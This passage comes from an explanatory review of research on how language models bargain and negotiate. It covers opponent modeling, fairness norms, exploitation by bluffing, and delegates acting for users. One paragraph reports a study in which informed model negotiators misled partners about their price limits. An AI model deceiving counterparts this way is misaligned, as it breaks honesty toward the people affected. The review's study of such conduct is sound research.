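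Liu and colleagues prove that the error in a candidate's simulated reward is at most the sum of the errors in predicting the partner's remaining replies. Their method should therefore be easier to apply to an ultimatum game, where the partner replies only once per round, but they didn't test one.

### Putting a number on the partner's patience

Arnold (2026), in *Game-Theoretic Solvers with Bayesian Opponent Modeling and Moral Rhetoric Framing for GLEE*, describes an agent in which formulas choose the offers and a language model writes the messages that go with them. The agent is designed for GLEE, a competition in which agents play bargaining, negotiation and persuasion games against people and other AI agents.

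In the bargaining game, two players take turns proposing how to split a sum that may lose value every round. Suppose a payoff is worth only a fraction δ as much to a player if it comes one round later. With no deadline, and if both players know each other's δ, the proposer's equilibrium share is

$$x^* = \frac{1 - \delta_{\text{opp}}}{1 - \delta_{\text{me}}\,\delta_{\text{opp}}}$$

The proposer should keep 53% if both players have a δ of 0.9, but 91% if the opponent's δ is 0.5 instead. The right offer therefore depends heavily on the opponent's patience, which the agent can't observe.

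The agent starts with ten candidate values of δ for the opponent, each with the same weight. Every candidate predicts how much the opponent will ask for. After each of the opponent's proposals, the agent updates the weights:

$$w_i \leftarrow w_i \, \exp\!\left(-\frac{(\hat{x}_i - x_{\text{obs}})^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

Here $\hat{x}_i$ is the share that candidate *i* predicted, $x_{\text{obs}}$ is the share the opponent asked for, and σ is 0.08. Suppose two equally weighted candidates predict demands of 55% and 75%, and the opponent asks for 71%. The formula gives the second candidate 87% of the weight. After a first proposal, Arnold's agent moves only a quarter of the way toward that result, which leaves the second candidate at 59%. Arnold added this damping after a single demand pushed the estimate of δ from 0.82 to 0.92 and turned a fair opening into a large concession.

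The offer depends directly on the estimate, so a language model's habits can't interfere with its use. Yet the estimate hardly affected the results. Arnold ran the agent against 11 types of scripted opponent, playing each type 400 times in each of the three games. He then reran the same games with fixed assumptions in place of the estimates. The average bargaining score fell from 0.238 to 0.234 and the negotiation score from −0.251 to −0.262, while the persuasion score improved from 0.269 to 0.312.

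Some of the agent's safeguards may explain this. In certain games, it opens with an even split and keeps its own share between 30% and 70%, regardless of the estimate. Patience may also be the wrong thing to estimate. A partner might demand half because it loses little by waiting or because it considers anything less unfair, and the formula treats both as patience.

The agent did worst against hardliners, which never move from an extreme demand. It averaged 0.011 against them in bargaining, compared with 0.467 against opponents that followed the theory. In negotiation, the median game against a hardliner ended without a deal. Better adaptation couldn't have prevented many of these failures, because the hardliner's fixed price often left the agent no profitable deal to accept. In the live competition, the agent finished 55th out of 198 teams.

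A separate component tracks which of five moral themes the opponent appeals to (care, fairness, loyalty, authority or purity) and picks a theme for the reply, favoring those that have worked before. In the persuasion game, where a seller recommends products whose quality the buyer can't see, buyers bought after 66% of the agent's loyalty messages and 31% of its care messages. Part of this gap arises because half of the care messages were honest advice not to buy. Among sales pitches alone, the figures were 68% for loyalty and 50% for care.

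The themes mattered much less when opponents had a concrete offer to consider. In bargaining, acceptance rates ranged from 12% for offers with authority messages to 18% for those with loyalty messages, and the rate with fairness messages was 17%. In negotiation, the differences weren't statistically significant. These are all correlations, because the agent chose the themes itself.

In division games, the opponent's moral language affects the agent's wording but not the split it offers. If the opponent objects that a split is unfair, the agent could respond by discussing fairness and then offer the same split again.

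### How well do models predict a person's next move?

*BehaviorBench* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on records of people playing economic games online. In one task, the model sees the rules and a player's choices in earlier rounds, and must predict the player's next choice. Huang and colleagues put all choices on a scale from 0 to 100 and measured how far the models' predictions were from the players' actual choices.

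Claude Opus 5 had the lowest average error, 17.7 points. GPT-4.1, which is more than a year older, came second with 18.1, ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol with 22.0. Errors varied widely between games. The lowest error was 9.4 for gifts in the dictator game and 21.0 for the amount sent in the trust game.

Seeing a player's earlier choices in the same game seems to help models predict the next one. When models had to predict a player's first dictator gift from that player's choices in other games, the lowest error was 19.4, about twice as large as when they could see the player's earlier dictator gifts. But a model could get this benefit by copying the player's last gift. Huang and colleagues don't report how accurate copying would be, so we can't tell how much the models understood about the players.

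The prompt also doesn't separate what the model predicts the player will do from what the model itself would do. It presents the player's earlier choices as the model's own and asks what the model would choose next. A model that expects a stingy player to stay stingy might still answer with the gift it prefers.

The task with play histories doesn't include the ultimatum game, but in another task models had to predict a responder's acceptance threshold from that person's choices in other games. GPT-5.6 Terra did best, with an average error of 12.4 points, compared with 15.6 for Claude Opus 5.

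An estimate this rough may be of little use to a proposer. Suppose a partner's threshold is equally likely to be anywhere from 0% to 50%. Always guessing 25% then gives an average error of 12.5 points. A proposer that offers 25% is refused half the time and earns 37.5% of the total on average. If it offers half, it earns 50%, the most it can expect. Real thresholds aren't spread this evenly, but the example shows that an equal split can be the best response to a rough estimate.

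### A missing estimate or a habit of accommodation?

Models may fail to use what they know about a partner because they don't have a usable estimate, or because a habit of accommodating the other side overrides the estimate they have.

The informed car sellers gave things away even though their prompts included the buyer's priorities and advice on how to exploit them. This isn't clear evidence of a habit, because the sellers may have lacked the estimate they needed most, that of the buyer's walk-away point. They were advised to keep the buyer close to that point but weren't told where it was. A seller who knows that the buyer badly wants a sedan still doesn't know how much extra the buyer would pay for one.

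Liu and colleagues' results suggest that both explanations are partly right. Their method supplies the missing prediction, but it also selects offers by how much they earn the negotiator, which would exclude needlessly generous ones. With Qwen3 and Llama 3.3, judging candidate offers without a simulation helped sellers much more than buyers. This would make sense if sellers are too accommodating and buyers mainly need better predictions, although results from three models in a single pricing game can't establish that.

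If models have a habit of accommodating their partners, it depends on the model, the role and the prompt. Qwen held out as a car buyer under the same rules it had as a seller, and Claude Opus 4.8 opened at $1 out of $10 when told to be greedy.

An experiment with an ultimatum game could measure the two problems separately. Just before the model makes an offer, the experimenter copies the conversation and, in the copy, asks the model how likely the partner is to accept 40% and 50%. Suppose there is $100 to divide and the model answers 60% and 90%. Offering $40 would earn $36 on average and offering $50 would earn $45, so an even split is the right choice given this vague estimate. If the model answers 84% and 90%, as in the earlier threshold calculation, offering $40 would earn about $50 on average and offering $50 would earn $45. A model that is supposed to maximize its earnings but offers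 $50 anyway isn't using its estimate.

That offer could still come from a preference for equal shares instead of a habit of giving in. An experiment could distinguish the two by having the partner ask for 60% after accepting 40% several times. A model that prefers equal shares should stay at 50%, while one that tends to give in would move toward 60%.

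## Can a partner exploit a model that adapts to its fairness standard?

If a model gives each partner whatever that partner insists on, partners have a reason to insist on more. A model that never adapts avoids this problem, but it misses deals with partners who sincerely hold a different standard.

### Why flexible negotiators reach more deals

Stastny and colleagues argue for flexibility using a small game in which two players each choose between a Bach and a Stravinsky concert. If both choose Bach, the first player gets 4 and the second gets 1. If both choose Stravinsky, each gets 2. If they choose differently, both get nothing. Bach gives the largest total, Stravinsky gives equal payoffs, and tossing a coin between the two gives the largest product of average payoffs (3 × 1.5). Two players who both want to be fair, but by different standards, can therefore end up at different concerts.

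A welfare function scores outcomes by one such principle. The basic agent in these experiments learns a cooperative strategy that maximizes a single welfare function and a punishment strategy that minimizes the partner's reward. It cooperates until the partner appears to cheat, then punishes for a while. Agents with different welfare functions do badly together. In the concert game they keep choosing different concerts, and in a more complex game they sometimes mistake a partner's attempt at fairness for cheating.

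The norm-adaptive agent has a set of welfare functions and works in three steps:

1. It starts by playing according to one function from its set.
2. If the partner seems to be cooperating under a different welfare function, the agent draws again from its set.
3. If the partner is cheating, the agent punishes it, as before.

In the concert game, these agents failed to coordinate only when their sets had no function in common. In the more complex game, two agents collect coins on a grid. Some coins require both agents to collect them but benefit one more than the other. An agent that cares about equality thinks the one that benefits less should get extra coins to make up for this. Stastny and colleagues scored the results from 0 for a breakdown to 1 for the best outcome under either principle. An agent that maximized the total payoff scored 0.12 with a partner that disliked inequality and 0.69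 with a flexible partner.

When the roles were swapped, the same two principles scored 0.92 without flexibility, probably because they conflict only when the disadvantaged player is the one who wants compensation. The agents were also small neural networks that knew each other's rewards, whereas a language model usually has to guess what a deal is worth to its partner.

### Why it pays to hold out

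Stastny and colleagues note that players have an incentive to accept more than their favorite welfare function, because this prevents breakdowns. But a flexible agent ends up following the norm of any partner that accepts only one. The table shows both effects in the concert game. Each entry gives the first player's average payoff, then the second player's. The payoffs for two flexible players are calculated on the assumption that they go to each concert half the time.

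| | Second player is flexible | Second player insists on Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|
| First player is flexible | 3 and 1.5 | 2 and 2 |
| First player insists on Bach | 4 and 1 | 0 and 0 |

Each player does better by insisting if the other is flexible, and by being flexible if the other insists. Game theorists call this Chicken. If each player decides in advance, at random, to insist with a probability of one third, neither can gain by changing its approach. In one pairing in nine, both players insist and get nothing.

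Stastny and colleagues prove that some version of this tradeoff is unavoidable. In the concert game, if the players follow different norms and neither is exploitable, each can get at most what it would get under the other's norm, which is 2 for the first player and 1 for the second.

### Pretending to have a higher standard

A partner can also pretend to have a stricter fairness standard than it does. Suppose a model and a responder divide $10 in each of ten rounds. The responder would accept $4 but refuses it twice, losing $8. The model infers that the responder wants $6 and offers that in the remaining eight rounds. The extra $2 per round adds up to $16, so the responder ends up $8 ahead, while the model earns $32 instead of $60.

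Better inference wouldn't necessarily protect the model. A responder who sincerely requires $6 would have refused $4 in the same way, so the model can't tell from the refusals whether its partner is bluffing. The bluff also passes the norm-adaptive agent's checks if holding out for $6 looks like a different idea of fairness. A readiness to retaliate may not help either. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026) found that language models retaliated in at least 89.5% of the relevant games when a partner broke a contract, but a responder who refuses $4 hasn't broken any agreement.

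The model can make the bluff less profitable by offering $5 first. If the responder is bluffing and accepts $5 from then on, the model earns $40 over the last eight rounds, $8 more than by offering $6. If the responder sincerely wants $6, the model loses one round, which costs it $4. Offering $5 first is therefore worthwhile unless the model is more than two-thirds sure that the responder is sincere. A determined bluffer would refuse $5 too, but a third refusal cuts the bluffer's profit from $8 to $2, and a fourth turns it into a loss of $4.

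A model could also cap its offers at $5. A bluffer who turns down $4 twice and then gets $5 eight times ends up with $40, the same as if it had accepted $4 in all ten rounds. But this model never reaches a deal with a partner who sincerely insists on $6.

### Do partners inflate their standards?

People reject more offers when they know an AI is learning from them. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2023), in *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, had 213 people respond to offers of $1 to $6 out of $10, and told about half of them that their answers would train an AI they would meet in a later session with higher stakes. This group rejected more offers of $1 to $3 than the other group, but about as many offers of $4 to $6. A model trained on this group's answers would overestimate how much these people normally require.

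But in a second experiment, people rejected more low offers even when only others would meet the AI, so profit probably wasn't their only motive. In *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2025) had people train an AI to play the responder. Some of them would later make offers to it, so they could have profited by teaching it to accept anything. They still rejected unfair offers, which suggests they were following their intuitions about fairness. According to *The consequences of AI training on human decision making*, people kept rejecting more low offers even when their answers no longer trained an AI, so a threshold they raised to train it may become their real one.

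Language models also try to mislead their partners, but this doesn't seem to help them. In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) had five models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, bargain over groceries against copies of themselves. In some games, one side knew both sides' price limits, while the other knew only its own limit and a range for its partner's. The informed side was often misleading about its limit. In one game, a seller that would have accepted $1.29 called $1.95 a fair price.

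Yet the uninformed side got the better deal, the opposite of what game theory predicts. When only the seller was informed, Claude Opus 4.7's buyers got 69% of the possible gains and its sellers got 28%. For GPT-5.5, the split was 59% to 41%. Miceli-Barone and colleagues think the informed side conceded to high demands from the uninformed side. That would also fit the previous section's result, in which informed car sellers did worse. This is only mildly reassuring, because high demands seem to have worked, and a partner who feigns a threshold makes high demands and backs them with refusals.

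A partner may also be able to exploit a model through pressure. *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) tested buyer models against sellers who begged, insulted them or refused nearly every offer. Against the insulting seller, a model trained to negotiate captured more than three times as much of the gains as the most capable reasoning models. The other models may have earned less because they paid too much or because they failed to reach deals, so the result isn't clear evidence of exploitation. Still, models often concede readily, and Qian and colleagues warn that this invites exploitation.

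### Accepting unfair offers only some of the time

Yudkowsky's responder, which considers $5 of $10 fair but usually accepts $4, suggests a defense against bluffing. It accepts any offer *q* below $5 with probability

$$p = \left(\frac{5}{10 - q}\right)^{1.01}$$

An offer of $4 is accepted slightly less than five times in six. With an exponent of exactly 1, the proposer would average $5 whatever it offered. With the extra 0.01, every reduction in the offer lowers the proposer's average slightly.

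Firmer and softer policies both have problems. If responders refused every offer below what they considered fair, two players whose ideas of fairness differed by a cent would get nothing. If they always accepted $4, a proposer who could predict this would never offer $5.

A model can use the same idea when it is the proposer. When the responder in the ten-round game demands $6, the model offers $6 slightly less than five times in six and nothing the rest of the time. A bluffer then averages just under $5 a round over the last eight rounds, for a total slightly below the $40 it would have earned by accepting $4 in every round, so bluffing no longer pays. If the responder sincerely wants $6, the two still usually reach a deal, and the model averages about $3.33 a round instead of nothing.

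Players who honestly disagree about what is fair bear the cost. Suppose the proposer believes $4 is a fair offer, perhaps because it contributed more, and the responder believes $5 is. About one in six of their negotiations fails, so together they average $8.32 of the $10.

Yudkowsky's original post, *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*, has an example without random refusals. Two players get 8 points each if they don't cooperate. One thinks the fair result is 12 points each, while the other thinks it is 11 for the first player and 13 for the second. If the first player accepted 11 and 13, others would have a reason to claim the same standard. Instead, the two could settle on 10 for the first player and 11 for the second, so that each gets less than under either standard. They lose 3 of the 24 points available, but both still do better than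 if they hadn't cooperated.

In the discussion of that post, Stuart Armstrong proposed giving each player what the other considers fair, here 11 and 12 points. This wastes only one point. But a player's payoff then doesn't depend on how much it grants the other, so it has no incentive to be reasonable. With a penalty, excessive claims hurt both sides. In one example from *Cooperative Oracles*, a formal version of Yudkowsky's idea, each player believes it deserves 1.1 points and the other only 0.8. Each ends up with about 0.77, although they could have had 1 each by cooperating fully.

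Yudkowsky acknowledges on his page that nobody has derived this solution from more basic principles. The solution also assumes that the players can predict each other's policies. A partner that doesn't know about the random refusals has no reason to change its behavior, and is unlikely to work out the rule in ten rounds.

Small penalties can also fail to deter low offers when some players are too accommodating. Suppose most responders accept an offer of $3 with 70% probability, which leaves the proposer with $4.90 on average. If more than one responder in 14 accepts such offers 90% of the time, proposers who can't tell them apart will do better by offering everyone $3. A few overly accommodating language models could therefore make it profitable to give everyone low offers.

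### Whose standard should a delegate follow?

*SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents that negotiate for a user, cites an American legal principle that an agent must act loyally for the benefit of the person it represents and stay within its authority. That principle would let an agent adjust its offers strategically, since it may have to meet the partner's fairness standard to get a deal its user wants. But an agent that adopted the partner's standard as its own, and paid more than the deal required, would give away its user's money.

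The benchmark also separates what the agent may accept on its own from what requires the user's approval. In the ten-round game, the user could let the model offer up to $5 but require it to ask before offering $6. This would give the user a chance to keep the bluff from working, although the user would see the same two refusals as the model and might be fooled too.

A partner's standard may also depend on whether it is dealing with an AI. *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (2026) labeled players as human or AI. When the AI label meant that an AI was acting for a person, players labeled human offered an average of 3.2 points to opponents labeled human and 2.5 to those labeled AI. A delegate that learned its partner's standard from such offers and accepted it as fair would accept the lower amount on its user's behalf.

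Many people object to models that are too generous on a user's behalf. In *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, Niszczota and Antoniou asked representative samples in the UK and the US to rate how socially appropriate various decisions were. To measure shared norms, they paid participants a bonus for matching the most common answer.

In the first experiment, 1,153 people in the UK rated all 11 ways for a dictator to split £10 in whole pounds. The dictator was either a person or a language model acting for one. People considered an even split the most appropriate in both cases, but they rated eight of the splits, from giving nothing to giving £7, as less appropriate when a model made them. On a scale from −1 to 1, the difference was 0.21 for giving £4 and 0.20 for an even split. Since the two differences were so similar, people may have partly disliked the delegation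 rather than the unfairness.

In the second experiment, 1,505 people in the US rated how appropriate it was to reject offers in an ultimatum game. Their ratings were about the same whether a person rejected the offer or a model did so on the person's behalf. They considered it no more appropriate to reject a low offer from a model than the same offer from a person. But for offers of 6 or more out of 10, they rated rejection 0.12 to 0.17 points more appropriate when the offer came from a model. Niszczota and Antoniou suggest that people see such offers as unfair to the person the model represents.

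By this standard, a delegate should be willing to refuse unfair offers and shouldn't give away more than half. A model that gives in to the $6 bluff would violate the second part. However, these are ratings of single decisions, and people may act differently when their own money is at stake. Niszczota and Antoniou point to an earlier experiment with a repeated game, in which people were less likely to reject a generous offer if it came from an AI. The participants in Niszczota and Antoniou's study also knew nothing about what had happened before the offer. Someone who objects to a model offering $6 might approve if they knew the partner had already refused $4 and $5.
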